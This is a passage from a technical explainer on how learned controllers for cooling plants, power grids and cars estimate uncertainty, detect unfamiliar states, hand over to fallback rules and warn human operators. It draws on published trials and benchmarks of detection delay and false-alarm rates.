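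Google says the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. It measured the improvement against historical performance, so other changes at the plants may have contributed. The chart plots a twelve-month average, which would hide a short failure. If cooling energy were 50% above the baseline for one day, instead of 30% below it, the average would change by only about 0.2 percentage points.

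### How the filter works

The 2018 announcement does not explain how the system calculates confidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give the closest public description in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with the building-systems company Trane to test a controller called BCOOLER at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They call the core algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centres, but the commercial sites had more constraints and their cooling demand changed more often, so the details may differ.

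Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of its 12 settings, all within fixed limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes for each combination, along with 24 quantities that have limits of their own, such as the highest water temperature. For a quantity with upper limit $u$, an action $a$ survives only if

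$$\mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets how much caution to apply. In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER takes the surviving action with the highest score

$$-\mu_E(a)-\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$$

where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the average and standard deviation of the energy predictions. This penalty for disagreement is a form of pessimism.

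In the other 5% of decisions, BCOOLER explores by picking at random from the remaining actions, favoring those with a higher $-\mu_E+\alpha\,\sigma_E$. Disagreement among the networks therefore makes an action more likely to be chosen. Suppose the networks predict 500 kW for one action, with a standard deviation of 5 kW, and 510 kW for another, with a standard deviation of 30 kW. With $\alpha=1$, the first scores −505 and the second −540 in an ordinary decision, so BCOOLER chooses the first. In an exploratory decision, the scores are −495 and −480, so the second is more likely to be chosen. Trying it produces more informative data for the networks, which retrain every day.

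BCOOLER makes 288 decisions a day, about 14 of them exploratory. It applies the filter on limits before exploring, so it may try an action whose energy use is uncertain but, if the filter is accurate, should reject one that might overheat the building.

Because its limit is fixed, the filter can reject every action, whereas pessimism alone still picks one when all of them are equally uncertain. If the filter rejects every action, BCOOLER returns control to the building's conventional rules, so the filter also helps detect unfamiliar states, provided the networks disagree in them. But Luo and colleagues found that the list of allowed actions was sometimes empty only because the written constraints contradicted one another.

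### An example with a limit of 27°C

Suppose the air entering a server room must stay at or below 27°C, and the multiple $\alpha$ is 2. This example uses five networks instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short.

| Predictions (°C) | Average | Standard deviation | Average plus twice the deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 25, 26, 27, 28 | 26.0 | 1.6 | 29.2 | Reject |
| 25.9, 26.0, 26.0, 26.0, 26.1 | 26.0 | 0.07 | 26.1 | Allow |

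If the second action would actually produce 28.5°C, the filter has allowed a breach of 1.5°C. The five networks' predictions would then be close together but wrong, as in the earlier water-flow example.

Increasing the multiple $\alpha$ is a poor way to handle shared error. The filter would reject the second action only if $\alpha$ were above 14. At 14, an action with a standard deviation of just 0.3°C would need an average prediction of 22.8°C or less to pass, so the plant would waste energy on ordinary days.

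BCOOLER used a multiple of 1, and Luo and colleagues do not report calibrating it against a target miss rate. If the prediction errors were normally distributed and $\sigma_c$ measured them correctly, an action exactly at the cut-off would break the limit about 16% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because $\sigma_c$ leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, such as the chance of a sudden rise in load.

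Choosing among so many candidates adds to the risk. Suppose 40,000 of the 100,000 actions would overheat the room, and the filter catches all but 40 of them (99.9%). Actions that provide less cooling often use less energy, so those 40 may be among the actions that use the least, which are the ones the controller selects. The error rate could therefore be far higher among the actions it takes than among all the actions it checks.

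The filter also covers only the next 15 minutes. If the room is at 25°C and warming by 0.1°C a minute, the prediction for 15 minutes ahead is 26.5°C, which is within the 27°C limit, but the room will reach that limit five minutes later. The controller gets three more decisions before then, but they help only if the plant still has spare cooling capacity.

Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for one decision, how many chillers to run. The plant had to avoid switching chillers on and off more than once every two hours, and the networks could not predict that far ahead.

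### Networks that ignored the actions

The conventional controllers at these sites followed fixed rules, so many settings in their logs never changed. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on these logs often ignored the settings and predicted from the plant's state alone. The networks' prediction errors on the logs were low because the settings had hardly varied.

This failure would also disable the filter. If the networks ignore a setting, changing it doesn't affect their predictions or their disagreement, so the filter can't reject a dangerous value while keeping a safe one. Ten networks that all ignore the same setting can still agree closely.

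To find the problem, the researchers changed one setting at a time in a recorded state and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. In the records, running two chillers instead of one used more energy at a building load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of cooling) but less at 800 tons. The early networks' predictions did not respond to such changes. The average result of these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new version, ahead of ordinary prediction error.

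Two changes improved the networks' predictions. The researchers first cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, selected separately for each group of predictions. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the researchers trained them only on data from BCOOLER's periods of control. The conventional controller had produced about ten times as much data, but BCOOLER's contained a much wider range of actions. Discarding the older logs may also have removed examples of weather and loads that had not recurred since BCOOLER took over, so the change could have improved coverage of actions while worsening coverage of states.

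### Sensor drift

BCOOLER learned to compensate for badly calibrated sensors. In one case, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F at the main sensor.

This compensation could become an error once somebody fixed the chiller's sensor. The 47°F setting would then produce 47°F at the main sensor. All ten networks had learned the old difference, so they might well all predict that the setting was safe. Daily retraining would correct them slowly, because it used all the data collected so far. After three months, a day of new readings would add only about 1% to that data. Luo and colleagues report a large jump in readings after a recalibration, but they don't say how the filter responded.

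Monitoring would catch this error because the main sensor would show the breach. BCOOLER was automatically removed from control if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. But if the main sensor read 2°F too low, neither the filter nor the monitoring would respond, and the water would stay 2°F too warm. Automatic checks found many faults in the live data, but people found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that it had been removed from control.

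### What the live tests measured

BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads, and found that BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads. The researchers suggest that the controller has fewer useful choices when equipment is close to its maximum capacity. A wrong action would also be hardest to correct in those conditions.

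"Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning" includes a chart of the constraints at one site, where BCOOLER met them most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were too tight, and both controllers broke them. This is good evidence that BCOOLER could save energy without breaking limits much more often than the system it replaced. But an average rate does not show how severe the breaches were or whether they happened in unfamiliar states.

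The tests can't show how much the uncertainty filter contributed, because Luo and colleagues ran no ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to measure its effect. Weather, loads and equipment changed too much for them to compare versions in the time available. The limits on settings, the hand-written chiller rules and the engineers' frequent adjustments may account for most of the system's performance.

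There are also no published figures for how often the filter allowed or blocked wrong actions. An operator could estimate how often it allowed them by counting the breaches in the plant's records that followed an allowed action. It is harder to estimate how often it blocked them, because nobody observes what a blocked action would have done.

### Google's later statements

Google still used machine learning to run its cooling plants in early 2025, according to the Google podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*. Pellerzi, a senior engineer who says he is not an expert on the subject, recalled savings of 15 to 40%. He described watching the system turn down a chiller and wondering, "what is it doing?" The system then raised the fan and pump speeds a little and got the same cooling for less power, partly by using a forecast of the weather two hours ahead. A correct action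 can therefore look wrong at first, even to an experienced engineer. The episode gives no figures for rejected actions or handovers.

Google's 2026 publications add little. The passages on efficiency and cooling in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) do not mention learned cooling control. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a fleet-wide ratio of total energy to computing energy of 1.09 for 2025. That is very efficient, but the ratio does not separate the controller's effect from that of better buildings and equipment. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from learned cooling control are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. It also notes that Google's 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

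### What a confidence gate needs

Operators of a cooling plant could tie the confidence threshold to harm, as Zhang did for the simulated power grid, by simulating chiller failures and heatwaves. They should also record how often the threshold blocks good actions.

Some of this testing can happen at a real plant without risk. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the learned controller receives live readings and computes actions, which the plant logs but does not carry out. This would measure how often the gate rejects actions in real conditions, but not whether the accepted actions would have worked. The conventional controller would also still determine which states the plant entered.

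The gate also needs a smooth handover, because the fallback inherits the plant as the learned controller left it. If the learned controller switches off a chiller that must stay off for two hours, and the gate hands over control ten minutes later, the fallback cannot use that chiller for another 110 minutes. If the gate hands control back too readily, the two controllers might alternate whenever the uncertainty is close to the threshold. At the commercial sites, the learned controller could not resume after a manual shutdown until someone at Trane flipped a switch.

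A gradual handover protects the equipment, but if the room is already close to its limit, the fallback may need to raise the cooling quickly. Luo and colleagues removed the two hours after each handover from their analysis of BCOOLER's energy use. That made the energy comparison fairer, but it also means the results provide little information about the period when a bad handover would show.

Google's backup rules run on site, so they should keep working if the plant loses contact with the cloud. They may still fail in the same unfamiliar state as the learned controller if they use the same faulty sensor, or if the remaining chillers cannot meet the load. In the second case, no cooling controller can keep the room within its limit, and the operator has to reduce the servers' work or bring in more cooling.

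A more sophisticated fallback is not always safer. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2014 result in which simple rules outperformed a controller that plans with a model once the model's uncertainty exceeded about 67%. An optimiser is a good fallback only if its own model still describes the plant after the failure.

Operators can check this only by testing the fallback in difficult conditions. In Google's podcast episode, Pellerzi describes tests in which staff actually switch equipment off. When staff at one site practised emergency generator refuelling, they found that their plan had left out the time needed to empty a truck, which is at least 24 minutes for 7,200 gallons at 300 gallons a minute. To test a confidence gate in a similar way, operators could take a chiller out of service on a warm day, force a handover, and record whether the backup rules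 keep the room below its limit.

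## Benchmark scores and warning time

An alarm about an unfamiliar state is useful only if it leaves time to prevent harm. Most detector studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which measures how reliably unfamiliar steps score higher than ordinary ones. It does not depend on an alarm threshold, so an operator cannot tell from it when an alarm would sound.

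Other measures depend on the threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary steps that the detector flags. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of the unfamiliar condition to the alarm, and *lead time* is the time from the alarm to the harm. Every extra minute of delay leaves one minute less of lead time. The alarm comes early enough if

$$t_{\text{lead}}>t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{take effect}}$$

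An automatic fallback needs almost no time to detect or diagnose a problem, but its actions still take time to work. Extra cooling, for example, can take minutes to lower a room's temperature.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose a cooling plant's controller acts every five minutes, which makes 8,640 steps in 30 days. Only 12 of those steps are unfamiliar. A detector flags 95% of unfamiliar steps and 1% of ordinary ones.

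| Kind of step | Number | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 12 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary | 8,628 | 86.3 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.13% for half of them to be correct.

The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare unfamiliar steps are. If only six steps in the month were unfamiliar, the AUROC would stay the same, but the share of flags that were correct would fall to about 6%.

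### A correct alarm that comes too late

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flags in a row before raising an alarm. If false flags were independent, a 1% rate would produce three in a row only about once in a million steps, or once in nine and a half years with five-minute steps. But false flags tend to cluster because readings change slowly, so the improvement is smaller in practice.

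This rule also delays the alarm. Suppose a change begins at minute 0 and causes harm at minute 30. The detector correctly flags the steps at minutes 5, 10 and 15, and the operator needs 20 minutes to respond.

| Flags required in a row | Alarm sounds | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minute 5 | 25 minutes | Five minutes to spare |
| 2 | Minute 10 | 20 minutes | No time to spare |
| 3 | Minute 15 | 15 minutes | Too late |

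A step-by-step evaluation counts all three flags as correct detections. The AUROC is the same under every rule because the detector's scores do not change.

### Two benchmarks

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered gravity, masses, lengths and forces in two simulated balancing tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They tested three ways of estimating uncertainty on versions where the trained controller failed. The highest AUC for balancing a pole on a cart was 0.993, from an ensemble when the pole was four times its usual length. On a swinging pendulum, the ensemble's best score was 0.619, and no method exceeded 0.727. Each figure is a method's best result over many altered versions, so typical performance was lower.

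In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a newer benchmark that also measures detection delay, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated lunar lander. They fitted the detectors to 30 ordinary runs and tested each fault in 20 more. Each fault began a third of the way through a 500-step run, and a detector that never raised an alarm received the maximum delay of 334 steps.

PEDM, the transition detector that compares each new state with 1,000 predictions, had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. A detector that used simple statistics over a moving window scored 0.839 and took 49 steps. The table shows six of the nine faults.

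| Fault | Highest AUROC | That detector's delay (steps) | Shortest delay (steps) | That detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Engine stuck on one command | 0.919 | 45 | 32 | 0.889 |
| Every movement larger than in training | 0.927 | 297 | 27 | 0.899 |
| Movements gradually becoming larger | 0.869 | 326 | 81 | 0.799 |
| Sensor readings arriving late | 0.697 | 323 | 73 | 0.533 |
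| Larger movements after one action only | 0.636 | 334 | 146 | 0.470 |

For the last four faults, PEDM had the highest AUROC but usually raised its alarm near the end of the run or not at all. Mittag and colleagues attribute this to its alarm threshold, which was the highest score in ordinary validation data. PEDM's scores rose after a fault but often stayed below that threshold. Most other detectors set theirs at a high percentile of ordinary scores, so the delays partly reflect different tolerances for false alarms.

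In a follow-up study with 15 detectors and six simulated tasks, Mittag and colleagues set nearly every threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary scores. PEDM's average delay was then only 12.5 steps. The faults in the main comparison were also easier to detect, because the researchers kept only four that they could control reliably in all six tasks.

This threshold flags about 5% of ordinary steps, or about 14 false flags a day in a plant with five-minute steps. It also makes the short delays less impressive, because the benchmark counts the first flag after a fault begins, whatever caused it. A device that flagged 5% of steps at random would take 20 steps on average to raise that first flag, and the fastest detector in the follow-up took 11.1. Real false flags cluster, so they would probably take longer than 20 steps to appear, but some of the recorded detections are probably false alarms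 that happened to follow a fault. In the first benchmark, the detector with the shortest delay for the hardest fault had an AUROC of 0.470, which is worse than guessing.

Both studies also report the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the steps after a fault. The lowest average rate was 38% in the first benchmark and 13% in the follow-up. At 13%, the cooling plant would have about 1,100 false flags a month, and only 1 in 100 flags would be correct. The 1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example was therefore optimistic.

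Averaging recent scores improves accuracy but delays the alarm. At a medium fault severity, the follow-up's own detector had an AUROC of 0.929 and a delay of 2.2 steps when it used only the latest score. When it averaged the last 20 scores, its AUROC rose to 0.969 and its delay to 6.2 steps. With five-minute steps, these delays would be 11 and 31 minutes. If the harm came at minute 30, the version with the higher AUROC would raise its alarm one minute after the harm.

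### Scores that rise without a fault

Some detectors' scores rise during any run, even one without a fault. This can inflate benchmark results because many tests compare scores from before and after a fault begins in the same run.

To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took fault-free runs and labelled the last two-thirds as faulty. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, separated the two parts with an AUROC of 0.81. On runs with real faults, its AUROC averaged 0.90 by the usual method. When they instead compared each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free run, the average fell to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the follow-up, eight of the 15 detectors separated the falsely labelled part of a fault-free run from the rest.

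Plant records could mislead an engineer in the same way. If every fault in the test data happened in the afternoon, a detector whose score simply rose with outdoor temperature would look accurate. Comparing each faulty afternoon with afternoons without faults would expose the problem.

The choice of comparison can also change which design seems worthwhile. In a pilot that used one controller and the usual comparison method, giving the detector the controller's actions appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With ten controllers per task and comparisons at matching times, the gain was 0.01.

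### Adding up small deviations

Sequential tests check after each new reading whether the evidence so far justifies an alarm. The best known is CUSUM, the running sum of small excesses described earlier, which Page introduced in 1954. The version in *OOD-RL-Bench* subtracts an allowance $k$ at each step to keep ordinary variation from building up, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold $h$.

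Suppose ordinary errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fault raises the average to 1, and the engineer sets $k$ to 0.5. The sum then tends to fall by 0.5 per step in ordinary operation and rise by 0.5 per step after the fault. A standard approximation gives the following results for five-minute steps. The last row shows an alarm that goes off when any single error exceeds 3.

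| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, $h=3$ | 10 hours | 32 minutes |
| CUSUM, $h=5$ | 3.3 days | 52 minutes |
| CUSUM, $h=8$ | 66 days | 82 minutes |
| Single error above 3 | 2.6 days | 3.7 hours |

Raising $h$ by 1 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only about ten minutes of delay. For this small fault, CUSUM with $h=5$ is more than four times as fast as the single-error alarm and has fewer false alarms. If the fault raised the average to 3, both would respond within two or three steps. CUSUM is therefore most useful for slow drift, such as a temperature sensor that gradually becomes inaccurate. But if the small fault caused harm within 30 minutes, none of these settings would usually warn in time.

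CUSUM did poorly in both benchmarks. Its average AUROC was 0.495 in the first and 0.740 in the follow-up, where its average delay was 182.5 steps. It was not the best detector even for gradual drift. One likely reason is that the follow-up's version added up each reading's distance from a fixed average. A lander's height and speed change throughout a normal landing, so the sum can grow without a fault. Adding up the errors of a model that predicts the normal reading at each moment would probably work better.

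### Did the alarm come before the harm?

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) measured how many alarms would have come early enough to prevent an accident. A simulated robot arm had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. The researchers then changed the box in five ways and recorded 100 runs with each change. They counted it as an accident if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 cm onto the table.

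The researchers replayed each accident, stopping the arm one step before the fall, then two, and so on until stopping prevented the fall. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last moment when stopping would have prevented the fall.

The researchers tested a single-state detector, a sequence detector and PEDM, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of ordinary steps. All three had an average AUROC of about 0.90, but they flagged only 52%, 55% and 65% of accidents in time, respectively. The table shows the results for PEDM.

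| Change | AUROC | Accidents | Preventable by stopping | Accidents flagged in time | Accident-free runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

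PEDM detected the moving box almost perfectly by AUROC but flagged only 29% of the accidents in time. The published percentages match the accident counts only if they include accidents that stopping the arm could not prevent. If so, no detector could have scored above 40%, and PEDM flagged about 20 of the 27 preventable accidents in time. The fallback of stopping the arm was a bigger limitation than the detector, because the box keeps moving after the arm stops.

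With the heavy box, stopping could have prevented all 30 accidents, but PEDM flagged only 13 in time. The sensors measured position and movement, so the extra weight became apparent only once the arm handled the box.

Overall, PEDM flagged about 122 of the 198 accidents in time. But for three of the five changes, it would also have stopped the arm in nearly every accident-free run. Some of those stops might have been reasonable, because the arm often failed at its task without dropping the box. After the runs had ended, Haider and colleagues compared the alarm times with the last moment when an alarm would have been useful. The count of 122 is therefore valid only if stopping earlier than necessary would also have worked.

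### Warnings before a simulated car crash

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) sets a minimum warning time in its test. Its detector, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder to reconstruct images from a simulated car's front camera and raises an alarm when the recent reconstruction errors are large. The researchers gradually added darkness, rain, fog or snow until the learned driving program crashed the car or drove it off the road. An alarm counted only if it came during a three-second period that ended more than four seconds before the accident.

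For one driving program, the best autoencoder in the table below had an AUROC of 0.902. The researchers set each threshold to produce a target false-alarm rate in ordinary driving.

| Target false-alarm rate | Accidents predicted in time | False alarms in changed conditions | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 of 196 (76%) | 304 | 33% |
| 1% | 107 of 196 (55%) | 183 | 37% |

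With the stricter threshold, the detector missed another 42 accidents, and the share of correct alarms hardly improved. With the 5% target, the measured false-alarm rate was 4.2% in ordinary conditions and 13.4% in changed ones. The car often drove safely through weather that the detector correctly scored as unusual.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) criticises SelfOracle because it is linked to the driving program only by the images both were trained on. The study tests the driving program's own uncertainty as an alternative.

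### A competition that scored alarms

A 2021 round of *Learning to Run a Power Network* gave points for timely alarms (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Learning to run a power network with trust*, 2021). The learned controllers ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, and could raise an alarm to warn a human operator that they might fail. If the grid failed, an alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes beforehand. The organisers considered 10 minutes too short for an operator to study the problem, and an alarm more than an hour ahead too unselective.

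For a blackout with a lead time of $L$ minutes, a valid alarm earned

$$100\left(1-\frac{|35-L|}{25}\right)$$

points, or about two-thirds of that if it named the wrong part of the grid. An alarm 35 minutes ahead earned 100 points, and one 20 minutes ahead earned 40. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points, while avoiding a blackout earned the full 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

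Controllers also had a limited "attention budget" for alarms. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. Even starting with a full budget, a controller could raise only about 48 alarms in 30 days. The detector in the cooling example would raise about 98 flags in that time, so it would run out and might not be able to warn of a real failure.

Some teams based their alarms on trouble in the grid, without measuring how unfamiliar its state was. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an entry that raised an alarm when its controller could not resolve an overload. Waiting for an overload can leave little warning time, because a line in the simulation disconnects after a sustained overload of, for example, 15 minutes. If a blackout immediately followed the disconnection, an alarm at the start of the overload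 would earn only 20 points. To earn more, the controller would have to predict the overload.

The alarms had no effect on the simulated grid, so the competition could test whether a warning came at a useful time, but not whether an operator would have prevented the blackout.

### How much time each system allows

Engineers need to know a delay in units of time rather than steps, so the next table converts PEDM's 12.5-step delay in the follow-up benchmark. The signal interval comes from the *Sim2Signal* tests, and the five-minute intervals come from the grid competition and the commercial cooling trials. For congestion control, the table assumes one decision per 40 ms round trip. The 15-minute limit for an overloaded line comes from Marot and colleagues, and the other times before harm are illustrative calculations.

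| System | Time between decisions | Delay of 12.5 steps | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion control | 0.04 seconds | 0.5 seconds | About 0.04 seconds for a doubled window to fill a 500 kB buffer |
| Traffic signal | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 15 minutes for a queue growing by five cars per 90-second cycle to reach a junction 350 metres back |
| Power grid | 5 minutes | 63 minutes | 15 minutes before an overloaded line disconnects |
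| Cooling plant | 5 minutes | 63 minutes | 20 minutes for a room warming by 0.1°C a minute to go from 25 to 27°C |

Only the traffic signal's alarm would come in time. However, the benchmark used simulated robots and games, and more can change in a power grid in five minutes than in a robot between two decisions. A detector might therefore need fewer steps to raise an alarm on a grid.

Engineers can also run the detector more often than the controller. If the detector checked the cooling plant every ten seconds, 12.5 steps would take about two minutes. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because readings ten seconds apart are often nearly the same and add little evidence.

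The time before harm also varies widely within each kind of system. The server room in the earlier heat-balance example could warm by as much as 2.5°C a minute, too fast for an operator who needed 20 minutes to respond. A congestion controller that fills a buffer leaves no time for a person to respond. If it starves another sender for hours, an operator who finds the problem can still correct most of the harm.

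## Showing uncertainty to operators

When no automatic fallback takes over, an alarm helps only if an operator acts on it. Displaying the controller's uncertainty can influence when the operator looks more closely, takes over, or leaves the controller alone. Leaving it alone can be the hardest choice, because a correct action can look wrong, as it did to the Google engineer who watched the cooling system turn down a chiller.

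### What a display can show

| Display | Example from a cooling plant | What it helps the operator decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Uncertainty of 1.6°C | Whether this state is worse than another | Means little without a limit or a typical value |
| Trend | Uncertainty up from 0.3 to 1.6°C in an hour | When to start watching closely | Gives little notice of a sudden failure |
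| Category | "Normal", "check" or "take over" | Whether to act | Hides how close the state is to the next category |
| Reason | No training data for a chiller outage above 35°C | What to check first | May point to something unusual but harmless |
| Distance to a limit | 10 to 40 minutes until the room reaches 27°C | How long there is to respond | Only as good as the forecast |

The last row assumes a room at 25°C that is warming by 0.05 to 0.2°C a minute. If the display used only a central estimate of 0.1°C a minute, it would show 20 minutes, and an operator who needed 20 minutes might think there was just enough time. The range shows that there may be only 10 minutes.

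A category needs a boundary, which should depend on what a takeover costs. Suppose a needed takeover avoids harm $b$, a needless one costs $c$, and a share $p$ of flags are correct. Taking over on every flag is worthwhile on average if

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a correct flag prevents ten times as much harm as a false flag causes, more than one flag in 11 (9%) must be correct for the flags to do more good than harm. The detector in the earlier false-alarm example would meet this threshold when 12% of its flags were correct, but not when unfamiliar states became half as common and the share fell to 6%.

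### Experiments with pilots and drivers

An operator cannot judge from overall reliability, even when the figure is accurate, whether to trust the system now. If an aid is right 90% of the time, the pilot still has to decide whether this is one of the times it is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots using a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice in flight. Some pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while others had continually updated information about its confidence, including a trend. The updates brought pilots' trust closer to the system's real ability.

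Two driving studies found safety benefits from simple displays. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, displayed a simple drawing of an uncertain face in situations the automation could not interpret clearly, and drivers kept a longer time to collision. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed the level of uncertainty with seven bars. Drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers who didn't, but took over faster when they had to.

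Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested an uncertainty display on 34 people in a driving simulator (*Automation Transparency*, 2019). An automated car drove along a motorway for 20 minutes while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. Half the drivers had a display showing an animated heartbeat and its rate, which rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened. The screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase. Near the end, in the thickest fog, an alert gave the driver seven seconds to take over before the car would hit a stopped vehicle.

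| Average result | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 seconds | 2.09 seconds |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 seconds | 2.77 seconds |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

The difference in response time was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The display therefore seems to have helped mainly by preparing drivers before the takeover request. As the fog thickened, drivers with the display shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, while drivers without it hardly changed where they looked.

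The display also took effort to use. Drivers spent about 12% of their viewing time on it before the takeover request and completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice without looking straight at them.

The experiment could not test whether a real uncertainty estimate would have worked as well. The researchers linked the heartbeat directly to visibility, so it was right by design, and drivers could see the fog for themselves. Each driver also experienced only one failure in the main drive, when the heartbeat was at its highest. Months of false warnings might have taught them to ignore it.

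### How far the results carry over to control rooms

The finding that a warning can redirect a driver's attention before a failure probably also applies to grid operators, but the times in seconds do not. A driver watches one vehicle through a windscreen and can take over with a steering wheel in seconds, while a grid operator supervises hundreds of pieces of equipment through screens and may need minutes to work out what has changed. Checking another display could also be a greater burden in a control room, where operators already have many to check.

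Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Information Visualisation for Improved Situational Awareness & Critical Decision Making*, recorded the eye movements of two operators during training at the Australian Energy Market Operator, where each workstation had seven main screens. In one scenario, an operator spent two and a half minutes investigating an alarm, moving from the alarm list to a network diagram, market information and live grid measurements. The researchers found that operators have to combine fragmented information from inconsistent displays under time pressure. A separate uncertainty screen could make this harder, whereas a mark beside the affected line on the network diagram would at least put the warning where the operator already looks.

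Other control-room research has tested complete support systems, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues (2025) evaluated an AI-based system together with an improved interface for industrial process operators in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that such a system could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that operators who relied on it too heavily could become less aware of what the plant was doing.

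More direct evidence may come from *Future Operator Console*, a project at NESO, Britain's electricity system operator. Its plan includes guidelines on showing uncertainty, faults and missing data, and experiments on how operators notice and interpret alerts on a video wall. For now, most of the evidence for using uncertainty displays in infrastructure comes from cockpits and cars.

### Five premises

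The argument that showing uncertainty improves intervention has five premises: the estimate is right, the operator notices it, interprets it correctly, has time to act, and can do better than the controller. If each probability below assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance that a display helps in a harmful state is

$$P_{\text{help}}=p_{\text{right}}\times p_{\text{notice}}\times p_{\text{interpret}}\times p_{\text{time}}\times p_{\text{better}}$$

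Suppose the uncertainty estimate correctly flags 60% of harmful states, the operator has enough time to act in half of those, and acting then improves the outcome 80% of the time. Even a display that everyone noticed and understood would help in only 24% of harmful states ($0.6\times0.5\times0.8$). A better detector or an earlier warning can raise that figure, but better graphics cannot.

#### The estimate is right

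Zhang's simulated grid controller gives this premise some support, because its uncertainty was higher in the more harmful unfamiliar states. The earlier cooling example is evidence against it. Five networks agreed closely on a water flow that was far too low, so a display would have shown high confidence in the wrong flow.

Wrong information can also leave an operator worse off than no information. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with ice. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display showing the problem, and nine had a command display showing what to do. Accurate information from either display improved how pilots handled the ice. With inaccurate information, they did worse than pilots without an aid, especially if they had a command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar. This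 is a reason to be careful with a "take over" label in unfamiliar operating states, since it leaves the operator less room to disagree than a display that describes the evidence.

#### The operator notices

The eye-tracking results from the driving simulator support this premise over 20 minutes, but a control-room shift lasts for hours. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people began to miss changes after monitoring a visual uncertainty display for a long time. A sound or flash can attract attention, but operators learn to discount alarms if most are false. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of process-plant operators, warns that alarm systems and displays do not always adequately support the work they are meant for.

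Showing uncertainty to operators is harder when a controller is very reliable. Operators have good reason to spend their time on other work, so they are less likely to be watching when the controller fails.

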